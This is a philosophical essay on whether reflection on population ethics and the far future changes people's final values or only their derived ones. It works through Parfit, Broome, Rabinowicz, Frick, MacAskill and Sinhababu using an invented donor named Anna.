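# Moral value change through reflection on population ethics and the far future

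## The question and the terms it needs

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) brought it to the attention of academic philosophers, and people who study the long-term future of humanity now rely on it heavily. Some of them say that this work changed their values. The claim is hard to assess because it could describe several different events. Someone who makes it may have come to care about something she didn't care about before. Or she may care about the same things as before, but have found that they have a consequence she had missed.

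An invented case helps to distinguish these possibilities. Anna gives a tenth of her income to charities that prevent disease among poor people alive today. She then reads the closing pages of Parfit's book, where he compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the existing population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each is worse than the one before. Parfit asks whether the bigger drop is from peace to the 99% war or from the 99% war to extinction. He believes that most people would choose the first, and initially Anna does too, because billions die in the 99% war and extinction adds comparatively few deaths.

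Parfit thinks that the drop from the 99% war to extinction is very much greater than the drop from peace to the 99% war. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If all of this possible history were a single day, he writes, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion comes to about 0.4 seconds.) The 99% war leaves survivors who could continue that history.

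Anna finds this convincing. She now thinks the larger loss lies between 99% and 100%, she moves half her giving to groups that try to prevent human extinction, and she tells her friends that her values have changed.

### What the comparison turns on

A little arithmetic shows where Anna and her earlier self could differ. Let N be the number of people alive, and F the number who would live later if humanity survives. Let w be the weight that Anna gives to the loss of one future life, compared with the death of one living person. Suppose also, generously to Parfit, that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild and that F comes out the same as it would have under peace. Then the drop from peace to the 99% war costs 0.99N, and the drop from the 99% war to extinction costs 0.01N + wF. Extinction is the larger drop whenever

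wF > 0.98N.

With eight billion people alive, the right-hand side is 7.84 billion. A thousand births a year for a billion years would make F one trillion, so w would need to be only about 0.008. Anyone who accepts the long time span and gives future lives even a slight weight should therefore reach the same conclusion as Anna. If someone's w is exactly zero, the size of F makes no difference, so no fact about the Earth's habitability will change that person's view, at least by way of counting lives.

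The main positions in population ethics disagree about the value of w and the reasons for it. On the total view, one population is better than another if it contains a greater sum of wellbeing, so a happy life that never happens counts as a full loss. Neutrality is the view that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse, which sets w at zero. This view is hard to reconcile with other things that most people believe. Many people come to neutrality through a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. They reason that a person who never exists cannot be worse off. A defender of a person-affecting view can still call extinction a catastrophe for everybody who dies in it.

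Longtermism is the claim that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The total view makes the case for it especially strong, but people can accept longtermism without the total view, for instance because they think they can improve the lives of whoever exists later.

One might also count things other than lives. Parfit remarks that two different groups would share his ranking and appeal to the same fact about time. Classical utilitarians would point to the vast reduction in the possible sum of happiness. The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world-wide community, whose highest achievements probably lie in future centuries. Two readers could therefore agree about extinction but value quite different things. We can't tell from Anna's new ranking which group she is in, or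 whether she was already in it before her ranking changed.

### Final and derived values

A final value is something a person cares about for its own sake. A derived value is something she cares about because it serves, or follows from, something else she cares about. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. This is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, which is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answer has to be that something is good in itself, and the other things in the chain are good because of it. The entry is about what is good, but the same questions work for what a person cares about. Parfit draws a similar line between ultimate and instrumental aims, and notes that being rich is an ultimate aim only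 for misers.

A more formal version comes from Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay well known among people who write about rationality and the long-term future. ("Terminal value" is his term for a final value.) His model of a decision-maker has four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome given each action. Terminal values are the numbers attached to outcomes. Actions have no utility of their own. They have expected utility, which the decision-maker works out by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability given the action, and adding up:

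EU(A) = Σ U(O) · P(O | A).

His example is a brother whose sister has pneumonia. "Sister lives" has utility 1 and "sister dies" has utility 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the expected utility of giving it is 0.9 and that of withholding it is 0.3. Suppose the brother comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. He will then want to withhold it as strongly as he wanted to give it, though his wish for his sister to live has not changed.

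Anna's donation is an action in this sense, and a change in it can come from either side of the formula. Parfit's passage concerns only how bad certain outcomes would be, not whether a gift to a particular organisation lowers the chance of extinction. Anna also needs some belief about that before moving her money makes sense. The transfer alone is therefore poor evidence of a new final value. She might have thought for years that extinction was the worst outcome, and only recently come to believe that a private donor can do anything about it.

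The model is useful mainly because it is so simple, and Yudkowsky presents it as a sketch. He thinks real people often do not know which of their values are terminal, and he calls the attempt to find out "cognitive archaeology". Another limitation matters for Anna. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome on the list, so it cannot represent a sincere but vague concern, where the person has never decided how bad a particular outcome would be.

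"Instrumental" is also a narrower word than "derived". In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Miles Tucker separates three things that philosophers have meant by final value: value that is not instrumental, value as an end, and value that is not derivative. He defines derivative value as the value something has because something else has value. For example, Anna may care about people who will live a thousand years from now because she cares about people in general. Those future people are not a means to anything, but her concern for them is derived, since it would disappear if she stopped caring about people in general.

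### Believing that something is good and wanting it

So far "value" has meant what a person cares about. In ordinary speech it can also mean what she judges to be good. A moral belief is a judgement that something is good, bad, right or wrong, and a person can hold one without a matching desire. Someone who says "my values changed" may mean a change in what she cares about or in her moral beliefs.

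How moral judgement relates to motivation is an old puzzle. In the opening paper of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith sets it out as three propositions: moral judgements express beliefs; making a moral judgement is necessarily connected in some way with having a reason that motivates one to act on it; and motivating reasons consist partly of desires. Each looks plausible, but together they imply that a certain kind of belief necessarily brings with it a certain kind of desire, which is odd if beliefs and desires are separate states of mind.

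One way out is to deny the necessary connection. As Smith and colleagues report this position, moral education gives many people moral beliefs and also, contingently, a desire to do what they believe they should. If Anna is like this, her new donations may come from a desire to do the right thing that she has had since childhood. She has changed her mind about what the right thing is, and her concern for human survival derives from that new belief together with the old desire.

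Smith wants to keep the connection but allow for failures. On his view, a person who judges an option desirable either has some motivation to take it or is irrational. He takes from the philosopher Michael Stocker the observation that tired, ill or despairing people can see all the good there is to be done and have no will to do it. So even on a view that ties belief and desire closely together, a person can have one without the other, as Anna would if she believed Parfit's whole conclusion and felt nothing.

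Anna could also be somewhere in between: she may want to care about the distant future but find that, most days, she doesn't. People have desires about their desires, like the addict in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences who would prefer not to prefer smoking. David Lewis, in his paper from that symposium, starts from the idea that values are, roughly, what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, so he first has to ask what sort of attitude valuing is. He does not accept that it is simply believing a thing to be valuable.

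Parfit reports that a change in his beliefs also changed what he cares about. Having argued that personal identity is a much less deep fact than most of us suppose, he says that this new belief makes him care less about his own future and death and, in comparison, more about the lives of others. He lists this as a psychological effect, separate from the changes in moral view that he thinks the belief supports. This is one person's account of himself, and it does not settle whether the belief was a reason for the new concern or only its cause.

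### Five explanations of Anna's change

Anna may just have learned some facts. Perhaps she had assumed that humanity had a few more centuries at best. In that case, her w was above zero all along, and her estimate of F rose sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as preference change through belief. Its example is a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well drop the preference if she stops believing it. In Richard Jeffrey's model of such changes, the agent's evaluation of complete possible worlds stays fixed while her beliefs about which world is actual change. If this happened to Anna, her earlier self would have agreed with her as soon as someone mentioned the billion years.

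But she may have known since school about the billion years. Suppose she had also thought it good that happy people exist, whenever they live, but had never connected the two. When she reads Parfit, she draws a conclusion from a final value she already held. She gains a derived concern that a perfectly consistent reasoner would have had from the start, but no new final concern and no new information about the world.

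Her old concern may have been too vague for that. "I want things to go well for people" can describe a real final value and still leave open whether a world is worse because happy people are missing from it. If so, whether w was zero or positive was still unsettled before Anna read the book. Specification means making a vague final value definite enough to settle a case it did not settle before. It is easy to mistake for derivation, since in both cases the person will say that she saw what her values implied. But in specification, she could have made the value definite in the other direction and been just as faithful to what she cared about before.

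Anna may also mean what she says. In that case, her w was zero, and an empty Earth troubled her only on behalf of the people who would die. Now w is above zero, so she has acquired a final value. If w was instead tiny and grew, the change is reweighting, a change in how much one final value counts against another. The encyclopedia entry on preferences treats changes in basic evaluations separately from changes through belief, and notes that changes in basic evaluations leave a good deal unsettled. If a man comes to like mustard C better than his old favourite, A, that does not settle where he ranks mustard B, which used to sit between them. Similarly, Anna's new view of extinction does not settle how much the disease charities should lose, so she had to decide separately that it would be half.

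The remaining explanation is vividness, which requires no change in F, w or her reasoning. Vividness is how lively, detailed and immediate a person's mental picture of an outcome is. Parfit's image of history as a day with only a fraction of a second gone is vivid. Anna may have had the relevant concern and beliefs for years but lacked imaginative access, the ability to picture an outcome well enough for it to engage one's existing concerns. Some critics of discounting the future similarly suggest that people neglect their own later good because of an illusion that makes future pleasures and pains seem smaller.

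In a real person, these explanations probably combine. Anna might learn about the billion years, infer that extinction is worse than she had supposed, and act on that conclusion only because the image stayed with her. After a few years of giving and reading, she might care about the survival of humanity for its own sake.

Some economists would expect changes in factual belief to explain nearly all apparent changes in value. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and much else that looks like changing preferences can be explained by stable preferences and changed information, chiefly about prices and income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this works for every case, because the formal models of change through belief require fairly strong constraints. The explanation also risks becoming untestable. Whatever Anna ends up caring about, someone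 can claim that she already held a broader value that covers it, and then no observation would count as evidence of a new final value.

Anna's current behavior and her account of it fit all five explanations. Imaginary cases can narrow them down a little. Suppose astronomers told her that an unavoidable event would end human life in thirty years. If she cares about preventing extinction for the sake of the many people who would otherwise live, most of that concern should disappear, since few of them would now be born in any case. If her concern hardly weakens, humanity's survival has probably become a final value for her. But even a clear answer would show only what her concern rests on now, not whether she already cared about those future people before she opened the book. Yudkowsky also warns that the dilemmas people use to trace their values to a source can mislead.

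## What the arguments in population ethics ask people to give up

If Anna started out with w at zero, Parfit's figures alone could not have changed her mind. Someone would have had to argue against neutrality, or against the person-affecting view that often motivates it. Philosophers usually do this by listing several things that someone like Anna probably believes and showing that she can't keep them all. Whether her values changed then depends partly on which of her earlier beliefs she used to reject the others.

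### Adding one person

*Should We Value Population?* (Broome 2005) starts from the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome thinks this is our most common intuition about population, and he shares it. He argues that crowding doesn't explain it, because people who are already alive use resources too, and nobody concludes that we should stop trying to keep them alive. He also thinks the intuition has a large effect in practice. When economists value road safety, they count the people whose lives are saved but ignore the descendants those people will have, although the descendants' combined wellbeing will predictably be much greater.

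Hardly anyone is neutral about every possible life. It seems bad to create someone who will suffer constantly, and perhaps good to create someone whose life will be superb. Between these extremes lies a wide range of levels of wellbeing at which one more person seems to make the world neither better nor worse. Take two levels in that range, 1 and 3, and call the extra person Cain. If "neutral" means "exactly as good as adding nobody", then:

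1. Adding Cain at 1 is exactly as good as adding nobody.
2. Adding Cain at 3 is exactly as good as adding nobody.
3. Therefore, adding Cain at 1 is exactly as good as adding him at 3.
4. But adding him at 3 is better, because it is better for Cain and makes no difference to anyone else.

Line 3 follows because equal goodness is transitive: if x is as good as y, and y is as good as z, then x is as good as z. Line 4 relies on the principle that if two outcomes contain the same people, and one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, then it is better. Anna accepted this principle before she read any philosophy, and it is part of why she thinks the world improves when a charity spares a child from malaria. None of the premises is that creating people is good. Yet if Anna keeps both principles, she can be neutral about at most one exact level of wellbeing, and any life above that level makes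 the world better.

William MacAskill uses a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book defending longtermism. As Scott Alexander retells it in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the argument begins with a child who would have a horrible medical condition and be in constant pain. Having this child would be wrong. If the condition were made gradually milder, at some point having the child would be exactly neutral. Having a healthy child is better than having a child with that milder condition, so it must also be better than having no child.

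Both arguments have the same gap. Someone who is neutral about Cain says that adding him is neither better nor worse than adding nobody, but this doesn't have to mean that the two are equally good. They may be incomparable, which here means that neither is better and they are not equal either (Broome's word is "incommensurate"). Broome's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French Forces in Britain. Plausibly neither option was better, but they weren't equal in the way that two identical banknotes are. If adding Cain at 1 and adding him at 3 are both incomparable with adding nobody, nothing follows about how the two additions compare, so line 4 can stand.

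Broome thinks that this reply saves the word "neutral" and loses what made neutrality attractive. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, puts his objection into numbers, with Adam and Eve as the existing population:

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A and B are incomparable, since B only adds Cain at a neutral level. C is better than B because Cain gains 2, Eve loses 1, and everyone ends up equally well off. So A cannot be better than C, because then it would be better than B as well. But C differs from A only in that Eve is worse off, which is bad, and Cain exists, which is neutral. One would expect these two changes together to make C worse than A, but they don't. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can cancel good and bad things that happen at the same time.

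Broome's main example is global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people are ever born, and since small differences in population persist from one generation to the next, the total effect will probably be large. On the greedy reading, this effect would probably cancel the badness of the deaths, and global warming would be neither good nor bad. He finds that absurd. Greedy neutrality could also overturn the ranking that Anna and her earlier self both accepted. If the later lives fall within the neutral range and there are enough of them, their absence could cancel the badness of the last eighty million deaths, and human extinction would be no worse than the 99% war.

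Rabinowicz accepts the greediness but denies that it is a fault. In his view, Broome conflates two meanings of "neutral". If it means that adding a person leaves the value of the world unchanged, the addition obviously shouldn't cancel anything. If it means only that the addition makes the world neither better nor worse, cancelling is possible, and Rabinowicz defends neutrality only in this sense. He adds that Broome's own theory, on which there is a single neutral level of wellbeing but its position is vague, has a similar problem. Suppose Adam and Eve could live alone with wellbeing of 30 and 40, or live at 3 alongside a hundred other people at 3. To compare the worlds, Broome subtracts the neutral level from each person's wellbeing and adds up the results. If the neutral level is 1, the small world scores 68 and the crowded one 204. If it is 3, the scores are 64 and 0. If the level is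 vague between 1 and 3, it is indeterminate which world is better, and Rabinowicz doubts that this is any easier to believe than incomparability.

This reply seems to me too strong in one respect and right in another.

People's initial intuition seems to include the thought that they can leave extra lives out of the calculation, and Rabinowicz has to abandon that thought. Incomparability can also block the verdict that global warming is bad, but vagueness blocks it about as often, so Broome can't count this against Rabinowicz alone.

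The two positions have different consequences for someone whose preferences shift. For Rabinowicz, x is better than y if everyone is required to prefer x. For some pairs of options, a person may prefer either, and he uses this to explain how mere additions can be incomparable. If he is right, someone who used to prefer the world without Cain and now prefers the world with him has not corrected a mistake, since both preferences were permissible. If Broome is right, at least one of the two preferences was probably mistaken.

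Broome came to reject the intuition of neutrality but continued to feel it. He tells readers to "grit our teeth" and give it up, yet *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (Frick, 2014) quotes a 2012 passage in which he still describes its pull after almost fifteen years of arguing against it. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, a later essay, Broome adds that many people who feel this pull also think extinction would be very bad indeed, which means they had conflicting intuitions before anybody argued with them.

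### Different people, same number

Parfit's non-identity problem is another challenge to person-affecting views. In his depletion case, a community must decide whether to conserve certain resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for a while and then much worse for many centuries, though people's lives in those centuries are still worth living. The choice also affects which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they conceive children. A child conceived a month later would grow from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. After a few centuries, nobody alive under depletion would have existed under conservation.

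These people cannot complain that depletion made them worse off, because they would never have lived under conservation. So if an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, depletion is not worse than conservation. It may even be better, since it benefits the people alive when the community chooses. Almost everyone finds this hard to accept. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* gives a modern equivalent, a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now but would lead to much higher welfare for trillions of people from two centuries on. Without the policy, different people would exist in their place.

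Concern for people in the distant future doesn't always run into this problem. MacAskill imagines a hiker who drops a bottle on a trail and expects a barefoot child to cut herself on the glass, perhaps next year and perhaps in a thousand years. Most people say that the hiker should pick up the pieces however long the delay. Provided the child will exist either way, the glass makes her worse off, so a person-affecting view can explain the duty. Accepting it requires only the belief that people matter whenever they live, which isn't enough in the depletion case.

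In the case of depletion, the non-identity problem draws on the judgement that it is worse if people in later centuries live badly when others could have lived well in their place. A person who keeps this judgement has to drop the claim that whatever is worse must be worse for someone. Anna might not mind giving up that claim very much. She may have believed it only because every bad outcome in the cases she had thought about had a victim.

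If the two policies lead to equal numbers of people, the case shows at most that it matters how well off those people are, not that it would be better for there to be more of them. Anna could therefore condemn depletion and leave w at zero. But she can't also hold that every decent life is exactly as good as no life at all, because Broome's contradiction would return, with two different people in place of Cain at two levels of wellbeing.

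Several philosophers have considered protecting neutrality by limiting whose wellbeing counts, and Frick tests their proposals on a small version of the problem. A woman can have a child now, who will be moderately happy, or wait and have a different child, who will be very happy. Waiting would be no worse for her, and nearly everyone thinks she has a strong reason to do it. If the only people who count are those who already exist, she has no such reason, nor would she have any welfare-based reason to avoid having a child who would be miserable. If the only people who count are those who will exist whatever she does, misery can still matter as a special exception, but the happier child's extra happiness gives her no reason to wait.

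Counting only the people who actually end up existing leads to stranger results. Suppose someone must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Whoever creates J has acted wrongly and should have created K, because J exists and J's suffering counts, while K's does not. But by the same reasoning, whoever creates K has also acted wrongly and should have created J. Frick concludes that it is a mistake to look for a restricted class of people whose wellbeing matters. He thinks philosophers should instead ask how wellbeing gives anyone a reason to act.

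### From a small happy population to a vast one

In the mere addition paradox, also Parfit's, both the number of people and their wellbeing vary. Here is a version with small numbers.

| World | Population | Total wellbeing | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 at 100, plus 10 others at 40 | 1,400 | 70 |
| B | the 20 people from A+, all at 75 | 1,500 | 75 |

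The extra ten people in A+ have lives worth living, and their existence harms nobody. It is hard to see how adding them could make the world worse, so A+ is not worse than A. The same twenty people exist in A+ and B, but in B total and average wellbeing are higher and everyone is equally well off, so B seems better than A+. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.

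Many people could accept that, but the steps can be repeated. Adding 20 people at 30 to B and then leveling everyone to 56.25 raises the total from 1,500 to 2,250, now shared among 40 people. If each round doubles the population and leaves everyone with three quarters of the previous level, then after 16 rounds there are 655,360 people at a level of about 1. Each round looked like an improvement, so this world should be better than A. With enough people and enough rounds, the same reasoning leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

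The argument relies on the thought that adding good lives which harm nobody does not make things worse, on a preference for higher and more equal wellbeing among the same people, and on transitivity. A reader probably already accepts each of these, and also believes that A is better than the vast population at the end, usually called Z. The argument does not assume the total view. Someone who is neutral about new people is already committed to the move from A to A+, or at least to saying that A+ is not worse.

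Incomparability matters here, as it does in Broome's argument. If A+ is incomparable with A, rather than at least as good, it no longer follows that B is better than A. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) make this point in *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an introduction to utilitarianism. They also note that someone who treats a whole range of modest lives as incomparable with non-existence can deny that Z is better than A, but can't say that A is better than Z. That person has to call the two incomparable, and many people are sure that A is better.

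### What consistency can settle

At least one belief in an inconsistent set is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Four people could start with the four beliefs behind the mere addition paradox, each reject a different one, and all end up with consistent beliefs. The first accepts Z, the second says that adding the ten people at 40 was bad, the third says that levelling was no improvement, and the fourth says that "better than" is not transitive.

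The usual method for choosing among such options is called reflective equilibrium, a name that comes from John Rawls. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises whichever she is less confident of, until the two fit together. Any principle or judgement is open to revision, so she may reject a principle because it has a terrible implication, or reject a judgement because it conflicts with a principle she can't bring herself to doubt. The outcome therefore depends on how confident she was of each belief at the start, and even people who hold the same beliefs differ in how confident they are of them.

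People will probably have to give something up, however clever the arguments become. Chappell and colleagues report several impossibility theorems, which prove that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that people find attractive. Frick, who argues against the view that we have reason to create happy people, says that he has no knock-down argument against those who hold it, and that one would be hard to find because the disagreement is so fundamental.

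This gives a rough way to tell whether Anna derived her new view from her old values. Suppose she had always treated neutrality as a rule of thumb and been much surer that it is better for people to have better lives. Then dropping neutrality followed from what she already believed and how firmly she believed it. If she had been equally sure of both, she learned from the argument that they conflicted, and then chose between them. Her choice may have been reasonable, but it did not follow from her old values. Working through an argument can also change how sure she is of each belief, in which case neither description quite fits.

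### Accepting the total view

On the total view there is no paradox, because each step in the argument increases the sum of wellbeing and the Repugnant Conclusion is true. Defenders of the total view try to make this conclusion easier to believe. They argue that people are bad at adding up many small quantities. They also think that readers mistake a life "barely worth living" for a bad life, when the person living it has reason to be glad of it. Finally, they suggest that readers may unconsciously imagine themselves living in the two populations, and anyone would rather live in A.

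The rest of the case consists of objections to the alternatives. The average view, which ranks populations by average wellbeing, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but Alexander refutes it with a short example. Five billion people are in hell at −100, and five billion more are added at −90. The average rises to −95, and nobody should think the world has improved. On another view, a new life is good only when its wellbeing exceeds some critical level above zero. If that level is 10, adding a hundred people at 5 changes the value of the world by −500, and adding ten people at −20 changes it by −300. Creating ten people whose lives are worse than nothing would then be better than creating a hundred whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion.

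Chappell and colleagues argue that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is a small concession, because the total view satisfies all the other principles in the impossibility theorems. But how much a person concedes depends on what she believed beforehand. The chapter describes it as natural to think that lives worth living are inherently good. Someone who always thought so can come close to deriving the total view from that belief. But someone who began by agreeing with Narveson would have disputed it. To accept the total view, she would have to give up both neutrality and her judgement about Z in order to keep transitivity and some principles about comparing outcomes. If she had never thought about those principles, it would be odd to say that her earlier self valued them more than the happiness of the people in A.

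MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement saying that a theory shouldn't be decisively rejected just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. People who accept the statement have to give up less than people who accept the total view, because they can still think the conclusion counts heavily against a theory.

### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Frick defends the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would be miserable, but no moral reason to create a person just because her life would be happy. He tries to explain why our reasons to benefit existing people don't extend to benefiting people by creating them, and why a child's future misery counts against having her if her future happiness doesn't count in favour.

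Frick's answer begins with promises. I should not make a promise I can't keep, but I have no reason to make one just because I could keep it. The reason to keep a promise exists only once I have made it to someone. Frick thinks justice works similarly. It matters a great deal that people treat one another justly, but nobody concludes that we should create more people so that there can be more just treatment.

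He then argues that wellbeing matters because people matter, and not the other way round. A person matters because of properties she has, such as having a good of her own and being able to choose ends. Someone who never exists has no properties, so when a couple decide against having a happy child, there is nobody whose lack of happiness should concern them. *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020) develops this into a theory meant to handle the non-identity problem as well. Roughly, the couple's reason takes the form "if you create someone, make sure that her life goes well". They can satisfy it by having a happy child or by having none. If any child of theirs would be miserable, they can satisfy it only by having none. For the woman who is going to have a child and could wait to have a happier one, Frick adds a requirement that she choose the option that better meets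 the standard.

He also has an answer to the mere addition paradox, which involves denying that the ranking of two options must stay the same whatever other options are available. The available options might matter here because, if A and A+ are the only possibilities, 40 is the best that anyone can do for the ten extra people. If B is available too, whoever picks A+ has left them at 40 when they could have had 75. Still, this answer has a drawback, and Chappell and colleagues list rankings that shift in this way among the standard faults of person-affecting theories.

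Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more critical, arguing that he conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to bring about good states of affairs with reasons that concern particular people. His account does leave room for an opponent to agree that wellbeing matters because people matter, and still think that a happy life would be good for the person who got to live it and that this is a reason to create her. Frick's comparison with promises will not persuade anyone who thinks a happy life is more like a gift than a debt.

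Frick's way out looks more like derivation from existing values than the others do, at least for people who share his starting points. He takes a pattern that people already accept for promises and justice and finds it in their attitude to procreation, so nobody has to acquire a new concern. But the pattern supports the asymmetry only if wellbeing works the same way as promises and justice, and someone can disagree about that without failing to follow her own values.

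His view is also compatible with Anna's ranking. *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximize the number of happy lives, and the other is that humanity itself has final value, to which sustaining it is the appropriate response. Someone who relies on the second reason can think extinction would be a far greater loss than the 99% war and still think there is no moral reason to have a child merely because the child would be happy. So Anna could have come to agree with Parfit about extinction without giving up neutrality about individual lives.

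### Denying that "better than" is transitive

Suppose Anna thinks that A+ is better than A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. She can hold all three views if betterness is not transitive. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that the considerations relevant to comparing two outcomes can vary with the pair. Equality is prominent when Anna compares A+ with B, but she may care more about the loss of the best lives when she compares A with B.

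This route may seem the most faithful to a person's old values because she keeps her judgement about every pair of worlds. But those judgements don't tell her how to choose among all three, since she finds each worse than another. If she can exchange one world for another, she would pay a little to move from A to A+, a little more to move to B, and more again to return to A, leaving her where she started but with less money. To avoid this she needs a further rule for choosing, which her judgements about pairs don't supply, so this route only postpones the choice.

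### Refusing to follow the argument

Alexander finds every step of the paradox plausible but declines to go along with it. His version starts with five billion people at 100, adds five billion at 80, levels everyone at 95, and continues until a trillion people live at 0.01. He compares the experience to a mugging in which a philosopher gets you to agree that drowning kittens is worse than petting them, then proves that you must hand over your wallet or accept something ridiculous. He thinks accepting that it isn't praiseworthy to create happy people is only slightly awkward, and that accepting Z is much worse.

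If he had to take a position, he says, he would hold that it is always bad to create people whose lives are below zero, and neutral to slightly bad to create people whose lives are positive but below average. This position blocks his version of the argument at the first step, because the added people, at 80, are below the average of 100. But if someone proved that it had an appalling consequence, he would switch to different axioms, and if every set of axioms had such a consequence, he would stop applying axioms to extreme cases. He would also turn down the first improvement if he knew that the later ones led to a terrible outcome.

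Alexander's position is more methodical than his jokes suggest. A person can be surer that Z is worse than A than she is of any general principle about population, and reflective equilibrium allows her to keep that judgment and reject the principles that conflict with it. Turning down A+ because of what comes afterwards also resembles Frick's idea that the other available options affect how two worlds compare. Alexander gives up the hope of a theory that covers every case, and he admits that people will call this anti-intellectual. His values stay roughly the same, so there is no change to explain by derivation, though he might have to improvise when his intuitions don't cover a new case.

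A forum writer who sent MacAskill comments on a draft of the book objects to the questions themselves. He cannot imagine having the power to choose between whole populations. When he and his partner decided to have a child, he thought about the life he wanted and the commitments he was willing to make, not about whether the world is better with one more person in it. He asks how anyone would make some people worse off to benefit others, and what right they would have to do it. He also suspects that it makes no sense to call a world better without saying for whom.

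His complaint has some force against the exact choices in the paradox, which nobody will ever face. It has less force against population ethics in general, because ordinary decisions affect how many people live. In the discussion that followed, a commenter asked how a senator should judge a tax reform that would raise the birth rate, and the writer replied that he would not decide on the basis of the birth rate. But a senator who ignores the extra births in effect gives them no weight, which is how Broome thinks governments already treat population. If the question is which outcome is better, only neutrality could justify giving them no weight.

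The writer could answer that the senator is asking a different question. Broome ends his paper by suggesting that neutrality may still hold as a view about our responsibilities. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong if they decide not to. Perhaps governments, too, have no duty to promote or prevent births for the sake of the people who would be born. Someone could hold this view while agreeing with Broome about which worlds are better, and his argument might then change little about her decisions on population.

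## Whether reasoning can create a new final desire

Suppose the argument about Cain convinced Anna, and she now believes that it is good for happy people to exist. She could believe this without caring much about it, just as she might believe that a tax is unfair to yacht owners. But she has moved half her giving. Either the belief produced a new concern by itself, or it directed an older concern at something new. Philosophers have argued about whether a belief can produce a new concern by itself since at least the eighteenth century, when David Hume wrote that reason is "the slave of the passions".

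### The Humean theory of reasoning

Humeans think that beliefs move people to act only with the help of desires. Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, defends a strict version with two parts. The first concerns action: a person has a motive to do something if and only if she desires some end and believes that doing it can raise the probability of that end. The second, which he calls the Desire-Belief Theory of Reasoning, concerns where desires come from:

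- Reasoning creates a desire for M if and only if it combines a desire for some end E with a belief that M would raise the probability of E.
- Reasoning eliminates a desire for M if and only if it eliminates such a combination.

On this theory, every desire that reasoning creates is derived from another desire. Anna wants fewer children to die of malaria and believes that bed nets would help, so she comes to want a charity to buy nets. If she stopped believing that nets help, she would stop wanting the charity to buy them. A derived desire can also be for something that would constitute what a person already wants, rather than cause it. Somebody who wants a good evening can reason her way to wanting to see a film, because seeing the film would be the good evening.

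Sinhababu offers this as an empirical claim about human beings, so a single clear case of a person reasoning her way to an underived desire would refute it. The claim is only about reasoning. Hunger, falling in love and living through a war all give people desires without inference. Anna could therefore have acquired a new final value, but if Sinhababu is right, she did not acquire it as the conclusion of an argument.

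### Roberta's dismay

The philosopher Stephen Darwall proposed a counterexample in *Impartial Reason* (1983). Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and knows only vaguely that poverty exists. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States. Brown lung, a disease caused by cotton dust, is common among them. Their wages are low, and their employers use violence and other illegal methods to keep unions out. The film shocks and dismays her. In the discussion afterwards someone suggests boycotting one of the worst companies, and Roberta decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets.

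Darwall says that Roberta's vivid awareness of the workers' suffering is enough to explain her decision, without any earlier desire. He gives two arguments against the suggestion that she had always wanted to relieve suffering. If she had, she would have seen the film as an opportunity to satisfy this desire, which is not how anyone imagines her. People also tend to think about what they desire and look for ways to get it, but Roberta did neither before the film.

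Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, replies that Roberta's dismay is evidence that she already had the desire. In his account, desires not only cause action but also direct attention, and they cause pleasure when the desired thing becomes more likely and displeasure when it becomes less likely. Roberta had an unrealistically cheerful picture of other people's lives. If she already wanted people not to suffer, learning the truth would upset her just as Darwall describes. She wouldn't see the suffering as an opportunity, because she wants it to stop and would be equally satisfied if somebody else stopped it. To explain her earlier lack of interest, Sinhababu points out that he strongly wants his mother to be safe but passes most days without thinking about it, since she is healthy and lives in a safe place. A bad dream about her would activate the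 desire.

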